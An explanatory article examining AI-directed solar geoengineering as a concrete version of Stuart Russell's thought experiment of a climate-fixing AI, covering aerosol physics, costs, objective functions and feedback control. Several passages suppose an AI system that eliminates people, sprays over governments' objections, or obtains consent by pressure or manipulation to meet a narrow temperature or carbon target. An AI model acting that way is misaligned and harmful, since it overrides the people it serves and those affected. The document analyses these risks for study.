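# AI-directed solar geoengineering as a realistic version of the climate-fixing AI scenario

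## What is the climate-fixing AI example, and what is solar geoengineering?

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting a small share of sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. Scientists and officials also call it solar radiation modification. Its most studied form is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft would release sulfur dioxide or another material high in the atmosphere to form a thin haze of reflective particles. Nobody has done this on a scale that could change the climate.

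AI-directed solar geoengineering is a hypothetical based on that proposal, in which an artificial intelligence system, or a person, company or state that depends on one, runs an SAI programme to reach or hold a global temperature target, such as 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level. It interests people who work on AI safety because it adds a known physical method to an old thought experiment of theirs, in which a powerful system told to repair the climate does so by getting rid of people.

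### Russell's example and the King Midas problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a well-known version of the example on BBC Radio 4 in about October 2019, when his book *Human Compatible* came out. Wells reported the interview in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* for the news site Inverse. Russell asked listeners to imagine a very intelligent climate control system told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial concentration. The system works out that "the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings". Russell said a rule against killing might not help, because the system could persuade people to have fewer children until, more slowly, no one was left.

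The system in this story has one quantity to reduce, and human activity increases it. The system has no ill will toward people. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, which Conn (2016) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got his wish, and in Russell's retelling for the Carnegie Council (2020) he "dies in misery and starvation". Midas did want gold, but he didn't think to make an exception for food.

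A misspecified goal leaves out things that the people who set it care about, so fully achieving it can do harm. Misalignment is a broader term, which Russell defined for CNN (2023) as a mismatch between the objectives that AI systems pursue and the interests of human beings, whatever the cause.

The world can be described by a long list of quantities, x₁, x₂ and so on. If a system's objective depends only on x₁, say the concentration of carbon dioxide, then x₂ has no weight in the objective, and the system will give up as much of x₂ as is physically possible for the smallest improvement in x₁. Russell told the Carnegie Council that with machines of this design "the more we succeed at it the worse it gets", because a better optimiser finds more of these trades.

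Adding the missing items to the objective does not solve the problem, because nobody has a complete list of what people value. In the World Economic Forum's video interview *What is AI?* (2022), Russell describes a system asked to undo the acidification of the oceans. It finds an efficient catalytic reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everybody suffocates over several hours. If the designers protect the oxygen, a side effect poisons the fish, and if they protect the fish, they lose the seaweed. A person fetching a coffee needs no such list to know that the errand does not justify killing the other customers in the queue.

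That scenario is imaginary, but a small version of the problem has happened. An image classifier that chooses among roughly 20,000 categories can make about 400 million different kinds of mistake (20,000 × 20,000), and developers have usually trained such systems to make as few mistakes as possible, as if every mistake were equally bad. Google's classifier then labelled a human being as a gorilla. Nobody had intended to treat that error as equal to confusing two breeds of terrier, but the training objective did so by default. The case shows that capable engineers can ship misspecified goals without noticing.

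### Is the example far-fetched?

Many AI researchers think we shouldn't worry about superintelligent AI, for various reasons. Russell responds to several of them in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as when the problem arrives. If an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, we wouldn't wait until 2068 to start working on it.

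The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects more strongly that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal and yet fail to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell answers that the program may understand this perfectly well but carry on, because its objective gives those problems no weight. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) contains a similar reply to the writer Michael Shermer, that a system whose only goal is to make paperclips would wipe out humanity because its calculations favoured doing so, not out of emotion.

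This shows that such a system is not a contradiction in terms, but it does not make the system likely. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, lists five fallacies about AI identified by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. One is the belief that intelligence can be described "purely", apart from the goals, biases and limitations of a particular kind of agent. If she is right, it may not be possible to build a vast general intellect and give it a separate, single-line goal. Russell relies on the opposite principle, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell's example, that a self-driving car does not start refusing certain addresses as its driving improves, is rather weak evidence about minds.

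Other sceptics accept that misalignment is a real category of risk but object to the conclusions people draw from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* analyses misalignment alongside accidents, arms races and misuse. It argues that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

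A simpler problem with Russell's story is that it leaves out the method. His system prefers a world without people, but he doesn't explain how it would get rid of them against their resistance. SAI supplies a method that human scientists have already worked out, and planning it does not require superhuman intelligence. It can meet the temperature target with everybody still alive, and any harm would fall on whatever that target omits.

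However, the substitution changes the goal. Russell's system has to lower carbon dioxide, and SAI would fail that instruction because reflecting sunlight does not remove any. SAI fits an instruction to lower temperature, which aerosols can do quickly and cheaply. This is a plausible rewording, since governments state their shared climate goal in degrees.

### How stratospheric aerosol injection works

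The stratosphere is the layer of air that begins about 11 kilometres up near the poles and 17 kilometres up at the equator. It is useful for solar geoengineering because it has almost no rain. Material there can stay aloft for a year or more, while sulfur dioxide near the ground washes out within days.

In the usual proposal, aircraft release sulfur dioxide gas at an altitude of about 20 kilometres. Over several weeks the gas reacts in the air to form sulfuric acid, which condenses with water vapour into droplets about half a micrometre across, less than a hundredth of the width of a human hair. Winds carry the droplets around the globe within weeks and, more slowly, from the tropics towards the poles. The droplets scatter some sunlight back to space. Large droplets reflect less light per tonne of sulfur and fall faster. Within a year or two the droplets sink into the lower atmosphere, and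 rain brings them down.

If the particles last about a year on average, maintaining a layer that contains a million tonnes of sulfur means having to keep releasing roughly a million tonnes more every year. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so if a large programme stopped abruptly, the warming it had been offsetting would return quickly. Researchers call this termination shock.

To compare the gas with the haze, climate scientists use radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²). Positive forcing warms and negative forcing cools. For carbon dioxide a standard approximation is

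ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

where C is the present concentration and C₀ the pre-industrial one, about 280 parts per million. At 425 parts per million, close to the present level, the formula gives about +2.2 W/m². The Earth absorbs around 240 W/m² of sunlight, averaged over its whole surface and over day and night. Turning back one per cent of that gives −2.4 W/m². On paper, then, a haze that dims the sun by about one per cent would cancel the forcing from all the carbon dioxide that people have added so far. The two effects cancel only in the global average, since sunlight is strongest by day and in the tropics while greenhouse gases trap heat around the clock and everywhere.

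The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 was a natural test of this kind of cooling. It put about 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere (estimates run from roughly 10 to 20 million). Radiative forcing peaked at around −3 W/m². Global temperature fell by about 0.5 °C, and some cooling lasted for up to three years, until the particles had gone.

The Pinatubo eruption showed that sulfur in the stratosphere cools the planet, but it is a poorer guide to a programme that runs for decades. The eruption delivered a single pulse, and the oceans, which take decades to adjust, had no time to respond fully. The same forcing, if sustained, would cool the Earth considerably more than half a degree. Steady injection also adds sulfur to air that already holds droplets, which grow larger, so each further tonne cools less. Engineers therefore cannot work out the dose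 for a given temperature from the eruption alone and have to use models.

Two other proposals aim to reflect sunlight. Marine cloud brightening would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean so they reflect more light. Space mirrors would block or deflect a little sunlight before it reaches the atmosphere, and Elon Musk has suggested doing something similar with AI satellites.

### What exists today

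*Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) confirms that no solar geoengineering programme is large enough to cool the planet. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launches balloons carrying sulfur dioxide and sells "cooling credits"; the US Environmental Protection Agency put its reported releases into the stratosphere at about 0.1 tonnes. Pinatubo released some 150 million times as much. Harvard's SCoPEx project, which was meant to study the science behind SAI, was cancelled. The UN Environment Programme said in September 2026 that the evidence does not support solar radiation modification as a viable response to climate change. The European Union has nevertheless put €35 million into a tender for research on detecting it, out of concern that a government or company might go ahead without international agreement.

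The equipment doesn't exist yet either. The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Reflective, an organisation that promotes research on SAI, lists the work still to do, including a feasibility study for a new aircraft, hardware for releasing sulfur dioxide and an analysis of the sulfur supply chain. It estimates that small outdoor experiments on how the droplets form and grow would take four to eight years and cost $70–150 million. Testing whether the particles spread around the globe as models predict would take four to eleven years and cost $270 million to $1.14 billion. These estimates come from an organisation that wants the research done, and a government in a hurry might skip much of it.

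No solar geoengineering programme is under way, so no AI system is running one. People's hopes and fears about AI in this field depend on which of four quite different roles it would play.

### Four roles for an AI system

In the mildest role, the AI advises a government. Ministers ask it how to stay below 1.5 °C, it compares the options, and people decide what to do and fly the aircraft. Any official with access to a chatbot can already do a crude version of this. Ministers can still misspecify the goal, for example by asking only about temperature and cost, but someone has to read the answer and act on it.

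An AI system could also control the programme directly. States would agree on a target, and the system would use the temperature record to decide how much sulfur to release, where and when. This is the simplest form of AI-directed deployment. It resembles a household thermostat, which Russell told the World Economic Forum already counts as an agent, since it measures the temperature and follows two rules, one for too hot and one for too cold. A planetary version would face long delays and side effects, and might be far more sophisticated, but its goal could be just as narrow. An AI adviser would also effectively be the controller if a government approved every monthly dose it recommended.

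The system could be the tool of a single AI-empowered actor, meaning a person, company or state that could not manage the project without it. The AI might design the aircraft or plan the flights. It need not be misaligned, because the narrow goal is its owner's. The result would be unilateral deployment, in which one actor goes ahead without the agreement of the others it affects. Views on how likely this is depend partly on which actors people have in mind. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's climate institute, reports a researcher's finding that rogue players would probably not manage to take control of the planet's temperature. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that states and private firms are increasingly pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage. Both can be right, since a major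 power would have the money to deploy them.

The role closest to Russell's story is an agent without a sponsor, which pursues a temperature target though no government or company has told it to cool the planet. It would need money, sulfur, aircraft and airfields, and either people willing to work for it or machines to replace them. This role is wholly hypothetical and requires more of the AI than the others do. It also removes the party that others would normally bargain with or threaten, because an AI adviser, controller or tool always has a human institution behind it that wanted the cooling.

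## Why would a system told to limit warming choose aerosols?

Suppose someone instructs an AI system to hold global warming at 1.5 °C, and the system can recommend or use any means that would help. It has four options: cutting greenhouse gas emissions, removing carbon dioxide from the air, spraying aerosols and, as in Russell's story, getting rid of people.

According to the Royal Society's briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025), the decade to 2024 was already about 1.24 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, and current policies lead to a peak of about 3.1 °C this century. Staying at 1.5 °C by conventional means would require emissions to peak in 2025, fall by more than 40 per cent by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050.

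### What the levers cost and how fast they work

Emission cuts affect temperature slowly because carbon dioxide accumulates. Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, at about 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes. Cutting emissions to zero stops that total from growing but doesn't reduce it. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that reaching net zero would cost $4 trillion a year for thirty years. Some of that would pay for power stations, grids and vehicles that need replacing anyway, so the extra cost is smaller, though still very large.

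Carbon removal does shrink the total, but by the same rule of thumb, lowering the temperature by one degree means removing about 2.2 trillion tonnes, more than fifty years of emissions at today's rate. At an optimistic $100 a tonne, that would cost $220 trillion. The essay *How to cool the planet?* describes removal as a long-term cure that would need "an enormous industry", and aerosols as a cheap, fast-acting Band-Aid.

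The Royal Society considers reflecting sunlight the only known method that could begin to lower surface temperatures within years. The closest competitor is probably cutting methane, which breaks down in about a decade, so cuts take effect much sooner than cuts in carbon dioxide. But *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026), from the University of Chicago's Climate Systems Engineering initiative, favours stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) over methane cuts for limiting near-term warming.

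The cooling would come within years of the first large release, but somebody would have to build the aircraft first. That would take at least two decades, according to *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, a guide from SRM360, an organisation that explains solar geoengineering to the public. A wartime effort might be quicker.

### How much sulfur, and how much money

The Royal Society estimates, from studies with several climate models, that each degree of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, which is roughly half to all of what Mount Pinatubo released in 1991. SRM360 uses an estimate of about 12 million tonnes. A million tonnes a year cools the planet by about 0.1 °C in a global, high-altitude programme but by only 0.06 °C if aircraft release it over the Arctic alone.

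The range is wide because models differ in how the droplets grow and spread, and in how strongly the climate responds to a given forcing. Five models given the same 20 million tonnes a year produced forcings from −0.8 to −2 W/m². *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) estimates −2.5 W/m² and 2 °C of cooling for that amount, which is outside the five-model range and looks optimistic. Above 10 to 20 million tonnes a year, droplets may grow large enough to noticeably reduce the cooling from each added tonne.

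The aerosol dose depends heavily on the exact temperature target. BGR's *Study Shows That Launching Anti-Solar Spray Into Space Might Solve Heat Waves* reports an analysis of climate simulations by Lala Kounta of Michigan State University and her colleagues. Limiting warming to about 1.4 °C took up to 11 million tons a year, and limiting it to about 1.1 °C took up to 22 million. Choosing the target is therefore a large decision, even if it looks like a technical setting.

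Estimates of the direct cost have varied considerably. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) gives a rough estimate of $6 billion a year for a fleet and $2 billion for fuel to lift one million tonnes, or $8,000 a tonne. Smith and Wagner's *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs* (2018) presents a design for a special aircraft and estimates about $1,500 a tonne. Wake Smith's *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) estimates about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. Physics World gives $43 billion a year for one degree with the 2018 aircraft. The Royal Society's estimate of "a few tens" of billions seems the fairest summary.

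Smith and Wagner's often-quoted estimate, an average of $2.25 billion a year over the first fifteen years, is easy to misuse. *Counter-Geoengineering* compares it with the $4 trillion a year for net zero, but at $1,500 a tonne it buys only about 1.5 million tonnes a year, far too little for a degree of cooling. SAI is still far cheaper on a like-for-like basis. Even $43 billion a year is about one per cent of $4 trillion, and a century of SAI at $18 billion a year would cost less than six months of the spending on net zero.

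The direct cost excludes costs to other people. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from a group that researches the future of AI, estimates that indirect costs, such as lost solar power and possibly lower crop growth, could reach about $100 billion a year. That could be several times the cost of the aircraft and sulfur. A system that minimised only its operator's spending would ignore these indirect costs. AI Impacts still expects far greater benefits, of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

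### Would getting rid of people lower the temperature?

Removing people would be a poor way to meet a temperature target, even though it would stop emissions overnight. This conclusion is inferred from known quantities, not from a model run of the scenario.

If emissions stopped, the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there. Popular accounts often add that temperatures would keep rising. The World Economic Forum's *Could geoengineering help tackle climate change?* (2015) describes further warming as "baked in", and an essay carried by Energy Bulletin makes a similar claim. Modelling generally shows temperatures staying within a few tenths of a degree for decades after carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. The oceans keep absorbing carbon, which cools the planet, but they also keep warming up in response to past emissions, which lets the surface warm further, and the two effects roughly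 cancel. In neither account do temperatures fall back quickly.

In a September 2025 post, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather calculated that the 75 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide people put into the lower atmosphere each year mask about 0.5 °C of warming. The resulting particles also cause millions of premature deaths a year (Hausfather 2025). The Royal Society similarly estimates that human-made particles offset about a quarter of greenhouse warming. If people vanished, rain would clear these particles within weeks, and up to half a degree of masked warming would start to appear. Added to 1.24 °C, that would bring the total to about 1.7 °C, above the target.

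Methane levels would fall over the following decades and forests would grow back on abandoned farmland, reversing some of the extra warming. But a system with a 1.5 °C target would have killed everyone and still missed the target for years, perhaps decades.

This somewhat weakens Russell's example when the goal is to limit temperature, but it doesn't remove the worry completely. A system that was already spraying would have to keep offsetting whatever people emitted. If it planned over centuries and had machines to fly its aircraft, fewer people would mean less work, and some of the original incentive to reduce the population would return.

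### Three goals and four levers

Whether aerosols succeed depends on the goal the system is given. The table compares a temperature target, Russell's carbon dioxide target, and a broader goal of restoring oceans and ecosystems. The entries for removing people are based on the same kind of reasoning as above.

| Lever | Hold warming at 1.5 °C | Return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level | Restore oceans and ecosystems |
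|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | Probably too slow alone; stops further warming | No; stops the rise, and nature reabsorbs only part | Partly; limits further heating and acidification |
| Removing carbon dioxide | Yes, but over many decades and at huge cost | Yes, on the same terms | Partly; treats the chemistry, but extinct species stay extinct |
| Aerosols | Yes, within a few years of large-scale release | No | Partly; less heat stress, but acidification continues |
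| Removing people | No, for years or decades | No, not for many thousands of years | Partly; ends fishing and farming, but the heat and acid remain |

Aerosols do well only at limiting warming, and they do nothing to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. Seawater absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, and the two form carbonic acid. The added acidity reduces the carbonate that corals and shellfish use to build skeletons and shells. Dimming the sun can help marine life in other ways. In Kounta's simulations, the stricter target cut the intensity of marine heatwaves by 75 per cent and their duration by 80 per cent. A reef might therefore escape bleaching and still struggle to build its skeleton. The Royal Society cautions that there is little research on how marine life would fare overall.

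Removing people would not clearly achieve any of the three goals, including the one Russell's system had. Carbon dioxide would stop rising, but the system would also need carbon removal to bring it back to about 280 parts per million in a reasonable time.

### Writing the goal as a formula

An engineer might turn "hold warming at 1.5 °C" into a number to minimise:

J = Σₜ (Tₜ − T*)²

Tₜ is the global temperature in year t, T* is the target, and J is the sum of the squared differences between them over all the years of the plan. Squaring makes one big miss count more than several small ones with the same total, and it treats being too cold as just as bad as being too hot. Climate scientists have thought about the problem this way since at least 2010. "Geoengineering as an optimization problem" (Ban-Weiss and Caldeira) came out that year, and engineering work such as *A Planetary Cooling Hose*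 (2025) still cites it.

A toy calculation can compare the options for limiting warming. It starts in a year when warming is exactly 1.5 °C and assumes that warming grows by 0.025 °C a year if nobody acts. Each option's score is the sum of its squared deviations from the target over forty years.

| Plan | Assumption | J |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Warming grows by 0.025 °C a year | 13.8 |
| Remove people | An extra 0.5 °C appears at once and fades to nothing over forty years | 3.2 |
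| Cut emissions | Warming slows steadily and stops after 25 years | 2.8 |
| Aerosols only | Nothing for 20 years, then exactly on target | 1.8 |
| Cuts and aerosols | Both of the above | 0.9 |

The assumptions are crude, and the one about removing people favors that option, since J would be 10 if the extra half a degree persisted. Aerosols still do better than any other single option, even after a twenty-year wait for the aircraft.

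The best plan in the table, however, combines aerosols with emission cuts. If only temperature counts, the system should use every available method at once, whatever it costs people. Aerosols alone are the best plan only when the operator also counts money in the score. They improve the score by 12 for tens of billions of dollars a year, while adding the cuts improves it by a further 0.9 for trillions. Because aerosols alone nearly meet the target, the system then has little reason to pay for the cuts.

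The formula for J also stops at year forty. By then, the aerosols-only plan is masking a full degree of warming that would return if the spraying stopped. J doesn't include the masked warming or its possible return.

The Royal Society points out that different spraying strategies can produce the same average cooling but have very different effects on regional climates. These strategies all score the same on J, so a system that minimised J and cost would pick the cheapest, even if it badly disrupted rainfall somewhere.

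The obvious repair is to add the missing terms:

J = Σₜ [ (Tₜ − T*)² + a·Rₜ + b·(Tₜ − Tₜ₋₁)² + c·Nₜ ]

Rₜ measures how far rainfall in each region departs from normal, the third term penalises rapid change, and Nₜ is the share of the world's people whose governments haven't agreed to that year's spraying. The weights a, b and c set how much each of these matters compared with temperature.

- **Rainfall.** For the same drop in temperature, reflecting sunlight reduces global rainfall more than lowering greenhouse gases does. A larger a therefore favours a smaller dose, spread over both hemispheres, with emission cuts doing more of the work. The plan may tolerate some warming above the target.
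- **Rate of change.** Cooling the planet by one degree over two years adds 0.5b to the score, while doing it over twenty years adds 0.05b. The system would phase the aerosols in gradually. It would also count a sudden stop as a cost, which gives it a reason to keep going.
- **Consent.** Suppose governments representing 40 per cent of people object. Twenty years of spraying then adds 8c. Since aerosols alone improve the temperature score by 12, the system goes ahead over their objections if c is below 1.5, and holds back if c is higher.

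The consent term is the most troubling because it treats a refusal as a penalty that other gains can outweigh. The operator could instead prohibit spraying until governments agree. That is safer, but it may delay any action for decades, and it gives the system a reason to obtain consent by pressure or manipulation. Russell's persuasive climate system has the same flaw.

Measurement can't settle the right values of a, b and c, because they express what people are willing to give up. Gernot Wagner, the climate economist who worked on the 2018 cost study, makes the related point in *Solar Geoengineering To Cool the Planet* that the benefits of SAI exceed its direct costs by so much that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend rushing into it. He therefore uses a different test, which compares the risks of a world with solar geoengineering to the risks of one without it.

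### Wouldn't a capable AI know better?

Brooks objected that a clever enough program would see the trouble it was causing. This objection is stronger for today's language models, which were trained on a vast amount of writing about climate policy. If a minister asked one how to stay below 1.5 °C, it would very likely mention emissions, rainfall and the views of other countries.

Russell's answer still applies, because knowing what people wish is different from being built to act on it. A tobacco company may know very well that smokers would rather not get cancer, but that knowledge changes its behaviour only if something makes the company act on it, such as a law, a conscience or a fear of lawsuits. A system that minimises the first version of J has nothing like that, but it could still use its knowledge of human wishes to predict who will object and how.

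The strength of the objection depends on the AI's role. It is fairly strong for an adviser, since developers train chatbots to work out what a person means, and the minister can still reject a poor answer. It has little force for a simple controller that reads thermometers and sets doses, because such a controller has no information about human wishes. A government could accept an adviser's sensible plan and then hand the daily running to a program containing only T*.

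A better understanding of what people want wouldn't settle whether to use aerosols, because people disagree about them. AI Impacts judges the risks of SAI to be much smaller than those of letting climate change continue, while the Royal Society thinks SAI should, at best, supplement emissions cuts. A system that tried to do what people want would still have to decide whose wishes to follow and how to count people who have never heard of the idea.

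### People may choose aerosols too

If an AI system recommended aerosols, that would not prove it had gone wrong, because some thoughtful people also recommend them. One is Andrew Ng, who is sceptical about superintelligent AI.

Ng's letter *How AI Can Help Counteract Climate Change*, written just before the 2022 UN climate summit in Egypt, describes three jobs for AI: designing and flying high-altitude drones, modelling the uneven effects of the particles, and choosing which aerosols to use, where and when, with techniques "akin to reinforcement learning" (training by trial and error to maximise a reward). Ng answered the complaint that SAI would weaken the incentive to cut emissions by saying that seat belts also weaken the incentive to drive carefully, but we are still better off with them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because carbon dioxide emitted during SAI adds to the warming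 that would return if SAI stopped, whereas wearing a seat belt doesn't make the next crash worse.

*How to Cool a Warming Planet*, a letter from Davos, argues that there is no longer a plausible way to limit warming to 1.5 °C without geoengineering, and that reflecting one per cent of sunlight would cool the planet by about one degree. It says the effects would be uneven, but that a world with 1.5 °C of warming would probably be much more livable than one with 2.5 °C. It also warns of tipping points, such as a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north.

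Others reach similar conclusions by different routes. Hausfather's argument, like one of Ng's, is that people are already geoengineering the planet, "but badly". On his figures, pollution near the ground uses about 150 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide for each degree of cooling, more than ten times what the stratosphere would need. The economist Steve Keen, whose view of the climate is much bleaker than the mainstream one, calls it a desperate measure that we now have to take, in *Cool It!*

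An AI system told to save lives, with no mention of temperature, could also choose aerosols, on evidence that a careful person might accept or reject. *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* (Harding et al., 2024) estimates that cooling the world by one degree, from 2.5 °C of warming in 2080, would prevent more than 400,000 temperature-related deaths a year. The estimated probability that this benefit outweighs the direct health risks, from air pollution and skin cancer, is 61 per cent. The uncertainty is very large, with a 90 per cent range from 1.2 million extra deaths to 2.7 million fewer. The gains go mostly to hotter, poorer regions, while deaths rise in cooler, richer ones.

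The conditions attached to a plan are more informative than the choice of aerosols. Ng wants a global governance structure to decide whether to go ahead, and he suggests starting with experiments that cool the planet by much less than 0.1 °C and that people could stop at any time. He also presents SAI as a way to buy time for cutting emissions. A system minimising the first version of J would have no reason to adopt these conditions, since each one delays or limits the cooling. Ng hopes an optimiser could choose the aerosols "in a way that's equitable", but someone would first have to define what counts as equitable in a form the optimiser can score.

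## How would an AI steer the cooling?

Most research on steering a cooling programme uses a three-term rule simple enough to calculate by hand, rather than AI in the modern sense. In a climate model, this rule has held global temperature close to a target for eighty simulated years. Machine-learning systems, which are newer to the field, may be able to handle more goals at once, but their strategies are harder to check.

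### From measurement to injection

Suppose a group of states has agreed on a temperature target and bought the aircraft. The programme then repeats one cycle, probably once a year. Satellites and weather stations measure the temperature and the thickness of the haze. A computer compares the temperature with the target and calculates how much sulfur dioxide to release at each latitude. The aircraft release it, and the surface slowly cools. In the next cycle, the computer adjusts the dose using new measurements.

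Cavraro (2024), in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*, divides such a cycle into two loops. A slow loop sets target temperatures over months or years, and a faster one adjusts the injections to reach them. Some of the measuring equipment already exists, such as an instrument on NASA's Terra satellite that monitors aerosols worldwide.

A government could calculate the whole programme in advance from a climate model and follow it whatever happened, which engineers call open-loop control. Closed-loop control, or feedback, uses each new measurement to correct the next dose. According to *Dynamics of the coupled human-climate system resulting from closed-loop control* (MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues, 2013), feedback might compensate for uncertainty about both the forcing and the climate's response to it. Cavraro shows the difference with a toy model of the economy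 and carbon dioxide, in which some parameters could be up to 20 per cent wrong. The open-loop plan ran about five years behind the intended path, while the feedback version soon settled onto it.

*The Engineering of Climate Engineering* (MacMartin and Kravitz, 2019), a review of the field, describes a more relevant test. Researchers tuned a feedback controller in one climate model and then ran it in a second. For simplicity, the controller dimmed the sun directly instead of adding aerosols. In the second model, a schedule calculated in advance drifted away from the temperature target, but the controller reached it, even with errors of 50 per cent in the assumed sensitivity to sunlight. A real programme would also have to move from the models used to design it to a planet where it had never been tried.

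### Three temperatures and three patterns of haze

The global average is a poor guide to where the aircraft should fly. Aerosols released at the equator cool the tropics too much relative to the poles, and aerosols released in only one hemisphere shift the tropical rain belt. Researchers therefore often control three quantities, which Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, define as:

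T₀ = (1/A) ∫ T(ψ) dA

T₁ = (1/A) ∫ T(ψ) sin ψ dA

T₂ = (1/A) ∫ T(ψ) ½(3 sin²ψ − 1) dA

Here T(ψ) is the average temperature at latitude ψ, dA is the area of the thin band at that latitude, and A is the Earth's surface area. T₀ is the global mean temperature. T₁ is weighted by sin ψ, which runs from −1 at the South Pole to +1 at the North Pole, so it rises when the north warms more than the south. T₂ is weighted from −½ at the equator to +1 at the poles, so it rises when the poles warm more than the tropics.

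If the whole planet warms by 1 °C, T₀ rises by 1 and the other two do not change. If only the Northern Hemisphere warms by 1 °C, T₀ rises by 0.5, T₁ rises by 0.25, and T₂ does not change. Greenhouse warming raises all three, because the north has more land, which heats faster than ocean, and because the poles warm more than the tropics.

The haze has matching patterns. Its optical depth, a measure of how much sunlight it keeps from passing straight through, can vary with latitude as

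AOD(ψ) = ℓ₀ + ℓ₁ sin ψ + ℓ₂ · ½(3 sin²ψ − 1)

where ℓ₀, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ set the strength of an even layer, a tilt towards one hemisphere, and a thickening towards the poles. Four release points, about 5 km above the bottom of the stratosphere, are enough to produce rough versions of all three.

| Quantity to control | Value around 2020 in the model | Haze pattern that mainly moves it | Where aircraft release the gas |
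|---|---|---|---|
| T₀, global mean | 288.13 K (about 15 °C) | ℓ₀, an even layer | 15°N and 15°S |
| T₁, north against south | 0.76 K | ℓ₁, thicker in one hemisphere | 15° and 30° in that hemisphere |
| T₂, poles against equator | −5.98 K | ℓ₂, thicker towards the poles | 30°N and 30°S |

This works because winds in the stratosphere carry air towards the poles, and material released in one hemisphere mostly stays there. The three controls interfere with each other, but mostly in one direction. An even layer lowers T₁ and T₂ as well as T₀, and a tilted one changes T₂ as well as T₁. The controller can therefore set ℓ₀ for the global mean, allow for its side effects when it sets ℓ₁, and then allow for both when it sets ℓ₂. Aircraft can't release a negative amount of gas, so a programme can't warm one region to balance another, and ℓ₀ has to be at least as large as the size of ℓ₁ plus ℓ₂.

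Three quantities are few compared with everything people care about in the climate. MacMartin and Kravitz say simulations show that at least three can be controlled, and they are fairly sure the limit is below 100.

### The feedback rule

For the global mean, the rule that sets next year's haze is

ℓ₀[k+1] = F[k+1] + K_P · e[k] + K_I · (e[1] + e[2] + … + e[k])

where e[k] is the error in year k, meaning the measured temperature minus the target. F is the feedforward, the best advance estimate of the haze needed. The second term is proportional to the latest error. The third, the integral term, is proportional to the sum of all the errors so far. K_P and K_I are constants, called gains, that set how strongly the controller reacts.

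Kravitz and colleagues used a very-high-emissions scenario in which the planet warms by 0.0595 °C a year. In their model, one unit of optical depth cools the planet by about 5.26 °C, so the haze's optical depth has to rise by 0.0595 / 5.26, or about 0.011, every year. They set both gains for the global mean at 0.028 per degree. Their formulas imply that an even layer needs about 60 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year per unit of optical depth.

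This example uses those constants with invented temperatures. In year 1 there are no errors to correct, so the controller uses the feedforward alone. Year 1 turns out 0.10 °C too warm, and year 2 is 0.05 °C too warm.

| Year | Feedforward | Proportional | Integral | Total ℓ₀ | Sulfur dioxide (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.028 × 0.10 = 0.0028 | 0.028 × 0.10 = 0.0028 | 0.0276 | 1.7 |
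| 3 | 0.033 | 0.028 × 0.05 = 0.0014 | 0.028 × 0.15 = 0.0042 | 0.0386 | 2.3 |

Without feedback, the doses in years 2 and 3 would have been 1.3 and 2.0 million tonnes. If year 3 then came out exactly on target, the proportional term would drop to zero, but the integral term would stay at 0.0042, so the dose for year 4 would be 2.9 million tonnes instead of 2.6. The integral term corrects for an advance estimate that is too low every year, perhaps because the droplets reflect less than expected. The errors add up until the extra dose covers the shortfall.

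Larger gains correct errors sooner but can make the programme unstable. The haze takes about a year to respond to a change in the dose, and the oceans take much longer. A controller with gains set too high would keep adding sulfur before the earlier doses had taken effect, overcool the planet and then cut back too far, so the temperature would start to swing between too warm and too cold. Kravitz and colleagues chose gains that correct errors over about five years.

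### What the controller achieved in simulation, and what it missed

Kravitz and colleagues published their test in 2017, using a detailed climate model that simulates how sulfur dioxide turns into droplets and how they grow, spread and fall. The controller had to keep T₀, T₁ and T₂ at their 2020 values until 2099 while greenhouse gases kept rising. It changed the dose at each of the four latitudes once a year.

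Without aerosols, the simulated planet warmed by nearly 5 °C. With them, T₀ typically differed from its target by 0.19 °C over the eighty years, T₁ by 0.06 °C and T₂ by 0.04 °C. A later set of 20 runs, shown in MacMartin and Kravitz's review, also met the three goals.

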